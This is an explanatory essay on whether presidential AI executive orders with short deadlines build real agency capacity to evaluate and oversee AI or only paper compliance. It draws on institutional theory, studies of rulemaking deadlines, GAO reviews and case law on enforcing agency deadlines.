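# Do deadline-driven executive mandates build AI safety capacity or only formal compliance?

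## What an executive deadline is, and how to tell capacity from formal compliance

An executive order is a written directive from the US president to federal agencies. Since 2019, presidents have governed artificial intelligence largely through these orders, which give agencies 30, 60, 90 or more days to publish guidance, write a plan, appoint an official or set up a test. Whatever is due by the deadline is called the deliverable.

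An agency can meet a deadline without getting any better at judging AI systems. Two kinds of capacity matter for AI safety. Evaluation capacity is the staff, money, tools and model access that an agency needs to test AI systems repeatedly. Oversight capacity is the ability to use the results to change, delay or stop the use or release of a system. Formal compliance means only that the deliverable exists on paper, whether or not it changes what the agency does. An agency with a working laboratory also complies formally, so the document alone is weak evidence of whether an agency has capacity.

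### From the order to the announcement

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, though the power is widely accepted. As Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a primer from Congress's research service, an order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power Congress has delegated. A later president can generally revoke it.

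Some orders start with a request from the president. Others start with an agency that wants a policy to cover the whole executive branch but has no authority over other agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, usually circulates the draft to interested agencies, often for three rounds of comments on the wording. Justice Department lawyers check that the order is legal, and the president signs it. Many agencies have therefore probably seen their deadlines, and argued about them, before the president signs. But presidents don't have to follow this process, and some important orders have skipped it.

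When an executive order covers many agencies, OMB often writes a memorandum that turns the president's general instructions into detailed duties. The agencies then produce their deliverables, and the White House announces that the tasks are complete. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 AI order, followed this process. OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, which required agencies to publish compliance plans and appoint Chief AI Officers to coordinate their use of AI and manage its risks. Other tasks go directly from the order to a single agency.

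The final announcement that requirements were completed is weaker evidence than it looks. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its partners, split the 2023 order into 150 requirements and searched for public proof of each. The White House claimed to have completed 21 requirements due within 90 days, but the researchers could confirm only 11. At 180 days they could confirm 49 of 69. Agencies may well have finished some of the unconfirmed tasks, since they reported on their work in very uneven detail. Even the confirmed tasks are limited evidence of capacity, because a published plan shows only that the plan exists.

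### Who sets the date, and why it is short

Congress can write a nonbinding target date, a hard deadline, or a penalty for missing a deadline into a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that when Congress sets no deadline, the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, still requires agencies to act "within a reasonable time". People affected by a delay can sue to compel certain specific actions.

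Judges also set deadlines. Mastrodimos (2023) cites *South Carolina v. United States*, in which a federal appeals court upheld an injunction that gave the Department of Energy two years to remove at least one ton of plutonium from the state. Mastrodimos's example of a presidential deadline is less demanding. In Executive Order 13891, the president set a date for agencies to issue regulations about their own guidance documents. A presidential deadline is also easier to ignore, because executive orders normally contain a clause that bars lawsuits over them. It is therefore mainly up to the White House that set the deadline to notice and care if an agency misses it.

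Presidents set deadlines because they can control timing. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) treats timing as a basic means of steering agencies, one that scholars had neglected while they studied appointments, procedures and budgets. Agencies usually know more about their subjects than the politicians who instruct them, so politicians find it hard to dictate the content of a good decision in advance, but they need no expertise to set a date or check whether an agency met it.

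The reasons for setting such short deadlines are more a matter of inference. A near deadline gives a task higher priority and gives White House staff an occasion to ask about it. It also helps with coordination, because if dozens of agencies cannot write their plans until OMB has issued its guidance, one late memorandum delays them all. The president's time is also limited. A 90-day task takes about 6 percent of a four-year term and a two-year task takes half, and a successor can revoke the order before slow work has produced anything.

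The shorter the deadline, the more it favours documents and new titles over new staff and skilled test teams. An agency can write a plan or give an existing official another title within 90 days. New posts normally need money from an annual budget, and a test team needs time to learn the systems it tests.

### Why organisations comply in form only

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers a sociological explanation for paper compliance. It proposes that organisations adopt parts of their formal structure, meaning their offices, positions, programmes and written procedures, to match what laws, professions and public opinion define as a proper organisation. The standard view had been that formal structure exists to coordinate work. Looking proper earns an organisation legitimacy, which brings money and improves its odds of survival whether or not the new parts do anything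 useful. Meyer and Rowan mention safety departments and No Smoking signs, which protect an organisation from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces the rules.

The adopted structure's general rules don't fit the particulars of the work, so applying them strictly would cause conflict and expose failures. The organisation therefore keeps the structure for show and lets staff carry on informally, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Goals become vague, data on results disappear from view, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Accreditors, boards and government agencies accept credentials and stated goals at face value, because looking closely would be disruptive for them too.

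Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where output is hard to appraise, as in government bureaucracies. The results of AI risk management are hard to appraise too. Anyone can see whether an agency has a Chief AI Officer, but there is no agreed measure of how much safer its chatbot became last year. Their article is theoretical, however. It draws its examples largely from schools and hospitals, and it offers hypotheses without testing them.

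Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of organisations and law, studied which laws invite this kind of response. Her 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, as summarised in Talking About Organizations' podcast episode *Organizations and Law* (2024), identified three features that leave organisations to decide for themselves what compliance means: ambiguity, regulation of procedures, and weak enforcement. Her case was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibited discrimination by employers but did not clearly define it. Employers responded by creating new offices and positions, and responses that survived legal challenge spread to other firms. A 1999 article she wrote with two co-authors followed one such response, the internal grievance procedure. Employers believed that having one shielded them from liability, however little it did about discrimination, and some judges came to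 accept its presence as evidence of a reasonable effort. Edelman (2016) later argued more broadly that courts look for policies without examining whether they work.

A presidential deadline on AI can easily have all three features. Words like "safe" and "trustworthy" are open to interpretation, the deliverable is often a procedure or an appointment, and no court enforces the date. The expected result is symbolic compliance, which is formal compliance that shows outsiders an organization is obeying while its daily practice stays the same. The analogy is imperfect because agency heads work for the president, who can dismiss most of them, while private employers never worked for the civil rights authorities. The White House can therefore find out whether an agency's practice matches its plan, if it wants to.

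### How an empty office might fill up

Meyer and Rowan saw some value in ceremony, because a respectable label attracts funding and people who publicly commit to a structure also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage". Similarly, an official appointed to satisfy a deadline may ask for staff in the next budget and get them.

There is some evidence, from the same field that Edelman studied, that assigning responsibility changes outcomes. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, combined federal workforce data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of the diversity programmes each had adopted. After an employer appointed full-time diversity staff, the odds that a manager was a white woman, a black woman or a black man rose by 11, 13 and 14 percent respectively. Diversity training, which doesn't make anyone responsible for progress,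 did not bring broad gains, and the odds for black women fell by 7 percent after it. Training worked better for white women in firms that had also made someone responsible.

These offices go back partly to executive orders. Big military contractors created the first of them after President Kennedy's affirmative action order of 1961. Later federal rules required contractors to assign the job to an official who "must have the authority, resources, support of and access to top management". Holding a government contract had no direct positive effect on diversity in management, but a federal compliance review, which about a third of the contractors underwent, raised the representation of white women and black men. In a companion study, *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, Kalev and Dobbin judged such reviews better than lawsuits at producing lasting change, though the effects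 depended on the regulatory climate. This is mildly encouraging for presidential deadlines, which can't rely on lawsuits but could be backed by reviews.

How far the lesson applies to federal agencies is less certain. Firms that appoint diversity staff may differ from firms that do not, although Kalev and colleagues controlled for stable differences between workplaces and got similar results when they compared adopters only with one another. An older study of government that they cite points the other way. It found that among 89 California state agencies between 1975 and 1981, those with affirmative action programmes made slower progress, possibly because they had started out more integrated. Also, an employer that hires full-time staff has already committed resources, so change after such a hire makes it plausible, but does not show, that an empty office can acquire staff and authority.

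### Five tests

On the day of the deadline, a symbolic office and the beginnings of a real one can look identical. Telling them apart requires evidence about what is behind the deliverable and what happens after the deadline. Each of the five tests below uses one observable indicator to provide that evidence.

| Test | Question | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Does the work have its own people and money? | Staff whose main job it is, and a line in the agency's budget |
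| Access | Can the staff reach what they are meant to examine? | An arrangement, already in use, that gives them the models, data or systems |
| Repeated use | Does the test or review run more than once? | Dated results from at least two rounds |
| Consequences | Has a result changed a decision? | A system that officials changed, delayed or stopped because of a result |
| Survival | Does it work after a president revokes the order, or after the date has passed? | New results from after that day |

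Resources, access and repeated use are signs of evaluation capacity, while the sign of oversight capacity is that evaluations have consequences. An agency can have one without the other. For example, it may have a skilled test team whose reports no one is required to read.

If Meyer and Rowan are right, respectable but idle offices survive very well, so the survival test should count only new work, not whether an office is still on the organisation chart. A team that fails this test may still have done good work. A new president may close a good team for political reasons, in which case the mandate left no lasting capacity, even if the team was useful while it ran.

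Consequences are the hardest to observe. If a team's test results never stop anything, the team may be powerless, the systems may have been sound, or the developers may have fixed the faults because they knew a test was coming. Even one documented delay is strong evidence of oversight, but a record without delays is consistent with all three explanations.

To see how the tests work, suppose a president gives a Pensions Office and a Housing Office 90 days to set up a process for testing the AI systems that help them decide claims. On day 88, the Pensions Office publishes a 30-page PDF that describes a testing process and names a deputy information officer to run it. That officer also has another full-time job, and the office's contract with the software vendor doesn't allow it to run its own tests. The Housing Office publishes a four-page notice on day 90. The office has five testers, $2 million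 a year for the work in its own budget, and a working copy of the claims system.

The White House lists both tasks as complete, and a reader comparing the two documents might well prefer the Pensions Office's. On day 90 the agencies already differ in resources and access, but the other tests of capacity take longer to apply. Over the next year the Housing Office tests its system every quarter, and in the third round the team finds that the software wrongly rejects applicants with two surnames. Officials hold back an update for six weeks until the vendor fixes the fault. The Pensions Office has no results to show. In month 16 a new president revokes the order. Two months later the housing team tests the next version anyway, because its funding never depended on the order and the programme's managers now want the results.

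The answers can change. If the deputy at the Pensions Office uses the PDF to win three posts in the second year and renegotiates the contract, the office will begin to pass tests it failed on day 90, as the optimistic account predicts. If the five housing testers had been on a six-month loan from other departments, the Housing Office would have had the same number of staff on deadline day but no budget line to keep them.

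## Deadlines in federal rulemaking: how often they are met and what agencies skip

Most research on agency deadlines concerns regulations, or rules, which are legally binding on companies and the public. Writing a rule is slow because the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposal, take public comments, and then issue a final rule that responds to the significant ones. Each step leaves a dated public record, so researchers can measure lateness far more easily for rules than for plans or appointments.

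### An early case against deadlines

Alden Abbott published two articles against deadlines in 1987, one weighing their costs and benefits and the other presenting case studies of the costs. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* summarises one of Abbott's arguments, that court deadlines narrow an agency's attention. A court usually sets a deadline because somebody has sued over a particular issue. The agency works to resolve that issue well enough to satisfy the judge and has less time for everything else. Porat gives the example of a suit led by New York over whether the Department of Energy's efficiency standard for furnaces was strict enough. Under a court deadline, the department would concentrate on how strict to make the new standard and might neglect its effect on competition among furnace manufacturers.

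Abbott also discussed gentler alternatives, which *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) lists: agencies could set their own deadlines or publish goals, and Congress could set nonbinding target dates. Case studies are good at revealing the drawbacks of deadlines, but they can't establish how common those drawbacks are or how much time deadlines save. That required data on many rules, which Gersen and O'Connell analysed two decades later.

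### Faster than other rules, and still late

When Gersen and O'Connell wrote *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, even basic statistics on how often Congress sets deadlines did not exist. They wanted to study timing as a means of control, so they included deadlines for starting work as well as for finishing it. Their data came from the Unified Agenda, the government's regularly published list of rules in preparation, where agencies record any legal deadline.

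About 8 percent of rulemakings had a deadline set by statute. According to figures Wu cites, deadlines sped up rulemaking by around 100 days on average, though the effect was modest at many agencies. Yet agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days after it for actions the government classed as significant.

These findings are compatible. Suppose a rule would take an agency four years without a deadline, and Congress sets a deadline of two years. If the agency then finishes in three years and nine months, it is three months faster than it would have been but still 21 months late.

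The average lateness can cover only rules that agencies finished. The 100-day average may partly reflect selection, because Congress probably sets deadlines for the rules it cares about most, and agencies might have hurried those anyway.

Agencies had missed deadlines on this scale before. In 1978 the Administrative Conference, which advises the government on procedure, reported that agencies had substantially failed to comply with every statutory time limit it had studied. In 2005 Congress's auditors found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had missed the deadline for 256 of 338 actions required by the Clean Air Act.

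### Counting the missed dates

In 2015 the R Street Institute, a think tank, published a broader count, Atherley's *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*. Atherley used a script to collect about 4,320 statutory deadlines from the Unified Agenda for 1995 to 2014. Nearly 2,700 entries had enough information to show whether the agency was on time. Agencies met 47.4 percent of those deadlines and missed more than 1,400.

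Atherley's method favoured the agencies, because Atherley assumed that an agency had complied wherever a deadline was vague. Atherley also counted interim final rules as finished rules, although they normally take effect at once and the public can comment only afterwards. An agency could therefore be counted as meeting a deadline by issuing a rule without first considering public comments.

The share of deadlines met varied widely from year to year. Agencies met more than 70 percent of their 188 deadlines in 2000, but less than 35 percent of their 180 deadlines in 2011. The number of deadlines was similar, so the difficulty of the work probably mattered more. Most of the 2011 deadlines came from the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, which each required hundreds of complicated new measures. Rates also varied by agency. The EPA and the Department of the Interior met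 well over 60 percent of their deadlines, while Transportation, Agriculture, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security each met between 39 and 41 percent.

Agencies did much better when a court had set the date.

| | Deadlines from Congress | Deadlines from courts |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 47% of 2,684 met | nearly 80% of just under 600 met |
| EPA | 64.5% met | nearly 90% met |
| Interior | 63% met | 81% met (Fish and Wildlife Service only) |

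Atherley thinks the gap suggests that agencies give court orders higher priority, but allows for other explanations. Several selection effects could produce such a gap even if judges had no special influence.

The mix of agencies alone may account for a little under half of the gap between how often agencies meet court deadlines and how often they meet deadlines from Congress. More than 500 of the court deadlines fell on the EPA and Interior, which are also the best of the large agencies at meeting deadlines from Congress. If Congress had spread its deadlines across agencies in the same proportions as the courts did, agencies would have met roughly 60 percent of them.

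The tasks also differed in size. Almost all of Interior's court deadlines concerned petitions to protect endangered species, and deciding whether to protect one species is a smaller job than writing the rules for a national insurance market.

Agencies may also have a say in the dates that end up in court orders. In 1993 a union and the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to limit workers' exposure to hexavalent chromium, an industrial compound that is dangerous to inhale. OSHA began a rule, then delayed it for most of a decade. A first lawsuit failed, but a second succeeded in 2002, and the parties settled on a timetable that required a proposal by October 2004 and a final rule by February 2006. OSHA met both dates. The lawsuit got the rule moving, but OSHA had agreed to the dates and had more than three years to do the work. By contrast,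 Congress often demands action within two years, although agencies typically need one to two years just to turn a published proposal into a final rule.

Finally, a judge can extend an agency's deadline if the agency cannot meet it in good faith. Atherley used the due dates that agencies reported. If an agency reported the extended date, a late rule would appear on time in the data.

Even so, court orders probably explain some of the gap. It is still about 25 percentage points within the EPA alone, and agencies have good reason to fear a judge more than a congressional committee whose attention is elsewhere. But the raw difference of more than 30 points overstates how much a court order improves the odds that an agency meets an otherwise similar deadline.

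### Political time and staff time

Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, studied why agencies meet some of Congress's deadlines and miss others, using all the rules with statutory deadlines in the Unified Agenda from 1995 to 2012. They took the perspective of an agency manager who has more tasks with deadlines than the staff can handle and must decide which to do first, given the agency's capacity and the political feasibility of each rule.

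In Bertelli and Doherty's theory, managers plan in political time as well as calendar time. Even a three-month delay may carry a rule past an election and into the hands of people who want to kill it. The published version of their paper centres on political feasibility. (The journal had retracted an earlier version, with their agreement, because of an error.) If they are right, a missed deadline may reflect a judgement that the rule had poor prospects, as well as a shortage of staff or neglect.

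*A Race for the Regs*, a study of laws passed between 1995 and 2014, found that Congress was more likely to impose rulemaking deadlines under unified government, when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. The proposed motive is to lock in policies before that control ends. The deadlines therefore tend to come with big new programmes, when agencies are least able to handle them. Atherley found that agencies met fewer deadlines in the first terms of Presidents George W. Bush and Obama than in their second terms. A president who signs a long list of short deadlines soon after taking office may have the same problem.

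### Publishing first and asking later

An agency short of time can save months by issuing a rule without first proposing it. The Administrative Procedure Act allows this for "good cause", meaning that public comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Agencies usually cite "impracticable" when a statutory deadline leaves too little time.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) that about 35 percent of the 568 major rules published from 2003 to 2010 had no proposal stage. Major rules include those with an economic effect of $100 million or more a year. GAO examined 123 of the rules that had no proposal stage and found that agencies had claimed good cause for 92 of them. The most common explanation, given for 36 of the 92, was that a legal deadline had left too little time. For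 31, agencies said that a law had already dictated the content of the rule, and for 19 they cited an emergency.

Deadlines may not have caused agencies to skip comment in all 36 cases. GAO recorded the agencies' reasons without judging them, and an agency that didn't want to hear from the public could use a deadline as an excuse. Skipping comment also did some good, since about 70 percent of the 123 rules involved federal payments, such as disaster aid or health care reimbursement, which a comment period would have delayed. Congress had sometimes accepted the loss of comment in advance. The Social Security Act, for example, allows the health department to skip comment when a law sets a deadline less than 150 days after its passage.

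Having many deadlines evidently doesn't force an agency to skip public comment. The EPA had more statutory deadlines in Atherley's data than any agency except the health department, yet it published a proposal for all 30 major rules it issued between 2003 and 2010. It may have finished late as a result.

How much is lost when an agency takes comments only after publishing a rule depends on whether it revisits the rule. In 77 of the 123 cases, the agency had some discretion over the content and asked for comments after publication. By mid-2012, it had issued no follow-up to 26 of those rules. One of the 26 defined a "pre-existing condition" for the Affordable Care Act and drew 4,627 comments, but the agency had published no response to any of them. Agencies did follow up on the other 51 rules and changed the text of 31, most often because of comments. For example, the Department of Homeland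 Security dropped two provisions of a rule on screening air cargo, which made the rule cheaper to follow. Since more than half of the revisited rules were changed, some of the 26 without a follow-up probably had faults that comments could have fixed.

GAO's later *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) shows a similar pattern in 116 major interim final rules that agencies issued without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of them, including 53 on the "impracticable" ground, which covers deadlines and other time pressures. They never issued a final rule for 64 of the 116. That lapse is less serious than the count suggests, because 30 of the 116 implemented a single pandemic loan programme for small businesses, and an agency has little reason to perfect the rules of a temporary programme. When agencies did issue a final rule, they nearly always documented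 how they had considered the comments.

The president can also pressure agencies to skip comment. In April 2025, a presidential memorandum directed agencies to repeal certain regulations without notice and comment wherever the good cause exception allowed it. GAO's review ends before this directive, so the directive's effect on how often agencies skip comment is not yet known.

### Less time for analysis

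Before an agency publishes an important rule, OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the rule and the agency's analysis of its costs and benefits. Porat used this review to examine whether stricter deadlines are associated with less thorough analysis. The sample was 72 EPA rules with large economic effects that the agency submitted to OIRA from 1995 to 2011. Courts set the deadlines for 47 of them and Congress for 25.

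OIRA reviewed rules with court deadlines in an average of 30 days, compared with 53 days for rules with statutory deadlines. The final rules under court deadlines were also shorter (71 pages compared with 89) and came out sooner after the proposal (506 days compared with 814). Only the difference in review time was statistically significant. The 308-day difference is large, but the rules varied so much that, in a sample of 72, it could be due to chance.

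Porat's measures are also indirect. A long rule may be padded, and a review may take longer because an official is away. More importantly, the comparison includes no rules without deadlines, so it can't show what deadlines do in general. It does suggest that the strictest kind of deadline limits outside scrutiny as well as the agency's own work. Art Fraas, who spent decades at OIRA, recalled that rules with court deadlines tended to be more complicated, and that reviewers often had time for only a few big issues. If that was typical, reviews were shortest for the complicated rules that most needed time.

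Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall came closer to measuring quality. In a 2011 study, as Porat describes it, they scored about a decade of the EPA's impact analyses on factors such as whether each discussed all the alternatives. Analyses scored higher when the EPA had more time to write them and when OIRA had more time to review them. This is a correlation at one agency, but it fits the common-sense expectation that people with less time consider fewer options.

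Extreme urgency can lead agencies to skip analysis. GAO found in 2026 that only 18 of 55 interim final rules written in response to COVID-19 gave information on costs and benefits, compared with 38 of 41 rules from before the pandemic. Most of this drop came from the small-business loan programme, whose 30 rules all lacked the information. Among the other 25 rules, 18 (72 percent) included it, still well below the earlier 93 percent. Agencies were responding to an emergency and not only to a deadline, so the comparison doesn't show how much a routine deadline affects analysis.

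### What a date buys and what it costs

Judges do not seem to expect less of an agency that rushed to meet a deadline. Wu searched federal appeals decisions that mentioned both statutory deadlines and the usual standard for reviewing agency decisions, and found that only 2 of 103 cases suggested a court might be more lenient because the agency had hurried. An agency with a deadline therefore has less time than usual to produce a rule that can survive a full challenge. Missing the deadline is often sensible, because replacing a rule that a court throws out may take longer than finishing the original late. Wu proposes that Congress offer agencies lighter judicial review in exchange for speed. This would suit agencies that want to act but lack resources, though it would be risky with an agency that opposes the law it must carry out.

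Deadlines also set back work that has none. Eric Biber argued in 2008 that a court deadline in effect moves staff and money to a task the agency had ranked lower, and away from tasks that may matter more. His argument is theoretical, and the costs are hard to count because nobody records what an agency would otherwise have done. The Unified Agenda shows missed deadlines but not, for example, an inspection programme's loss of two analysts. These costs may still be among the largest that deadlines impose.

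With an interim final rule, an agency issues an early version and promises to improve it. This can be better than waiting, especially when nobody knows enough at the start to write a good final version. But the statutory deadline usually applies only to the first version, so the revision has no deadline and has to compete with work that does.

There is also a strong case for deadlines. Agencies sometimes delay because an industry has captured them, because they are badly run, or because new leaders dislike a law passed under their predecessors. Many never act. Yackee and Yackee (2019) linked forty years of federal statutes to the rules of several agencies and found that agencies issued binding rules for only a minority of the authorisations they received. Congress could make a rule more likely by requiring it. *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines* (Stéphane Lavertu and Susan Webb Yackee,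 2014) found that, for rules an agency had already proposed, a statutory deadline made the agency more likely to commit to a target date and therefore more likely to finish. Atherley, citing the same study, adds that the target dates were often too optimistic. Deadlines may therefore increase the number of both late rules and finished rules.

Workers exposed to hexavalent chromium got no new rule in the 1990s, and a somewhat worse rule in 1996 might well have been better for them than a good one in 2006. Critics of deadlines tend to compare a rushed rule with a careful one, which leaves out the harm done while the careful rule is delayed. Whether a faster rule is better depends on how much harm the delay does, how much the agency still has to learn, and whether it can correct its mistakes later.

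### Guidance, plans and tests

Presidential orders on AI mostly require work other than rulemaking, so only some of the evidence applies to them. The rates at which agencies meet rulemaking deadlines are a poor guide, because a rule has to go through proposal, comment and OIRA review, while one office can often write a plan by itself. Agencies should therefore meet a larger share of their deadlines for plans. The advantage of court-set dates hardly applies, because executive orders normally bar lawsuits over missed deadlines.

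The evidence on public comment needs adjusting for AI orders, because much of what they require is exempt from notice and comment under the Administrative Procedure Act as general statements of policy or matters of internal management. An agency that writes such a document in 90 days without consulting anyone has usually skipped no legally required step, but it loses the information outsiders could have provided. They could point out a needlessly expensive requirement in a guide to testing AI systems, as they could in a cargo rule, if the agency made time to ask them.

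The findings on analysis and on displaced work apply more directly, since both effects come from having too few people and too little time. These effects may be stronger under presidential deadlines. A court can strike down a careless rule, which gives the agency a reason to be thorough even if it misses the deadline, but a careless plan seldom faces a comparable check.

Tests are the least like rules. A published rule stays in force until somebody changes it, even if the team that wrote it has moved on, but a testing programme stops when its staff leave, and its methods go out of date as AI systems change. The nearest parallel in the research is the interim final rule that nobody revisits. If a president sets a date only for the first test, the second has no deadline, like the review of an interim rule.

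## Who enforces a deadline: courts for statutes, the White House and auditors for presidential orders

When an agency misses a deadline set by Congress, people harmed by the delay can often sue, but enforcing a president's deadline depends on pressure from inside the government.

### How a missed date gets to court

The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* (Mastrodimos 2023) describes two other routes. A plaintiff can ask for a writ of mandamus, which orders an official to perform a clear legal duty, and many environmental statutes let members of the public sue an agency that neglects a mandatory task. All three routes require the plaintiff to have suffered a concrete harm. According to *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester 2024), a company or state that loses money because of the delay may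 be able to sue, but someone who merely disapproves of it cannot.

The Supreme Court limited these suits in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). The plaintiffs argued that the Bureau of Land Management was failing in its duty to preserve wilderness because it let people drive off-road vehicles there. A unanimous Court held that judges can order only a discrete action that the law requires, and gave the example of a rule due by a statutory date. Judges cannot enforce a general duty to manage land well. When they do order an agency to act, the agency still decides the content of the action.

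Because of this limit, courts can enforce roughly what formal compliance requires, which may not build capacity. If Congress told an agency to publish an AI testing plan by June and to manage AI risks responsibly, a court could order the agency to publish the plan but not to manage the risks responsibly.

When Congress has set no date, judges ask whether an agency's delay is unreasonable. Most appeals courts use the factors from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as TRAC. An agency's timing must follow a "rule of reason", and a timetable in the statute can indicate what is reasonable. Judges tolerate less delay when human health and welfare are at stake than when the interests are economic. They also consider how the delay harms the people affected and whether a court order would disrupt work of higher or competing priority. They can find a delay unreasonable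 even if the agency had no improper motive.

Federal appeals courts disagree about what to do when an agency misses a deadline set by Congress. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), the Tenth Circuit held that judges must order the agency to act. The Fourth and Ninth Circuits agree. The D.C. Circuit still weighs the TRAC factors, so a missed deadline doesn't win the case by itself. Its view matters more than most because many statutes send challenges to that court, often exclusively. Sylvester prefers the strict rule, arguing that the D.C. Circuit erases the Act's distinction between action "unlawfully withheld" and action "unreasonably delayed". The D.C. Circuit has a practical reason for caution, since a judge who puts one overdue task first also decides which other tasks must wait.

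A court that rules for the plaintiff usually sets a new deadline. The parties can also agree on one, as OSHA and its challengers did over hexavalent chromium. If a judge adopts the agreement as a court order, an agency that misses the new deadline violates that order. But according to research that Wu cites, courts have been willing to hold agencies in contempt but have almost never imposed sanctions, though judges have briefly jailed federal officials four times.

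Congress can also back a deadline with an automatic penalty, called a hammer provision. A 1984 law banned certain ways of disposing of hazardous waste unless the EPA regulated them in time. A 1990 law made the Food and Drug Administration's proposed food-labelling rules final if the agency took longer than 24 months. A president could do something similar with the government's own conduct by ordering agencies to stop using any system that hasn't passed a required check by a set date.

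None of these tools makes up for missing money. Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to process an application for a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, then repeatedly failed to fund the work, and the commission missed its deadline. By 2012 the Department of Energy, the applicant, had about $25 million left for a process it expected to cost $14 million a month.

### From a missed date to a final rule

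Mastrodimos follows a dispute that shows how long enforcement can take. In the 1990s the EPA missed several statutory deadlines to control toxic pollutants from vehicles, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued. In August 2000 the agency proposed a rule that identified the pollutants, set baseline requirements for gasoline, and promised a further rule. The new Bush administration issued the final version in March 2001. It retained the promise that the EPA would propose any further controls by July 2003 and take final action by July 2004.

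The agency missed both dates, and the Sierra Club sued again. The EPA argued that the statute required it to revise its rules only "from time to time", so its own schedule was not binding. In 2005 a federal district court rejected that argument because the regulation said the agency "shall" act by the date. The EPA published a proposal in March 2006 and the final rule in February 2007, about 32 months after the date it had promised.

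Mastrodimos credits the court's decision with forcing the EPA to issue a rule it didn't otherwise want. That seems right, since the EPA had done nothing by either date. But getting the rule took a determined plaintiff with lawyers and more than one lawsuit.

### Why an agency would bind itself

The second lawsuit was about a deadline the EPA had set for itself. Mastrodimos offers two explanations for why an agency with too many deadlines would add another and invite more litigation. A date in a regulation can commit the agency's next leaders, who must then comply, go through a slow repeal, or break the rule and risk a lawsuit. It can also persuade companies that the agency means to enforce its rules, so more of them comply voluntarily.

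A dispute at the Department of Energy shows the first motive's effect, whatever the department intended. Its regulations give the public 45 days to report technical errors in a finished efficiency standard, after which the department has 30 days to publish it. The Obama administration finished several standards in December 2016, but the Trump administration refused to publish them. A federal appeals court held that the department had to, and it published them in January 2020.

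Courts have not always enforced deadlines that agencies set for themselves. OSHA's regulations required a decision within 120 days of a hearing on certain proposed rules, but OSHA had still not made one long after its hearings on workplace smoking ended in 1995. It called its dates "aspirational only", and the D.C. Circuit agreed. More recent decisions have mostly enforced such deadlines, relying on a principle from a 1954 deportation case that agencies must follow their own rules. Mastrodimos considers the case a weak fit, because it protected an individual's rights and many deadlines protect nobody in particular, but suggests that courts could enforce deadlines on the broader ground that whoever makes the law should also obey it.

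This works only if the date is in a regulation. Guidance binds nobody, and an agency can withdraw it quickly, so outsiders normally can't enforce a testing schedule that an agency writes into its own AI plan.

### How lawsuits redirect staff

Lawsuits get agencies to finish work, and they probably explain some of the better record on court-set dates that Atherley found. They also let plaintiffs influence what an agency works on. Mastrodimos cites an official count of 141 deadline suits under the Endangered Species Act between 2005 and 2015, covering 1,441 species.

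An agency may also have to obey several court orders at once. In March 2017, courts in Washington ordered the EPA to finish overdue rules for 33 categories of pollution source, in batches due between December 2018 and June 2020. When several states later sued over a missed deadline for landfill emissions, the EPA admitted that the deadline was binding but asked for more time than the states wanted, partly because it had other court orders to obey. The judge still ordered it to act.

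Deadline suits may do more good than harm if plaintiffs sue over dangers that an agency has wrongly neglected. But no one has to show that the overdue task matters more than the work it displaces. The TRAC factors include competing priorities, but the stricter courts don't apply them when Congress has set a date.

### The hurried rule in court

Courts can strike down even a rule issued on time if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored relevant data or didn't explain its choice. The EPA argued in the vehicle case that it lacked the information for a sound rule and would be open to this challenge if it had to act. Agencies have reason to worry, since Wu found almost no appeals decisions that made allowance for haste.

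An agency that skips public comment to meet a statutory deadline takes another risk, because the deadline alone does not give it good cause to do so, Wu explains. Some courts will excuse the omission if the deadline is very tight and the statute complicated. They have accepted 49 and 60 days as tight enough, but not 12, 14 or 18 months, and they distrust an agency that did nothing until the deadline was close. Congress can remove the doubt by waiving the comment requirement in the statute, as it did in 1996 for some farm regulations due within 90 days. Skipping comment may hurt the agency later even when it is lawful, because an agency's replies to comments are often its best evidence that it considered the objections.

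### Dates that outsiders cannot enforce

Executive orders usually end with two clauses that weaken their deadlines. One bars lawsuits by providing that the order creates no enforceable right. The Administrative Procedure Act would be little help anyway, because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under it. People can still challenge a rule that an agency issues to carry out an order, so litigation can block work under the order but can't normally speed it up.

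The other clause makes the order subject to available appropriations, the money Congress has provided. An agency that lacks the funds for a test team can therefore miss the president's deadline without disobeying the order. Dropping the clause would change little, because the Constitution gives Congress control of spending.

Enforcement falls to officials with other means of pressure. OMB prepares the president's budget and reviews important rules, so agencies have reason to cooperate with it. Inspectors general audit their own agencies, but neither they nor GAO can compel an agency to follow a recommendation. Congress can hold hearings, change budgets, or turn the president's instruction into a statute.

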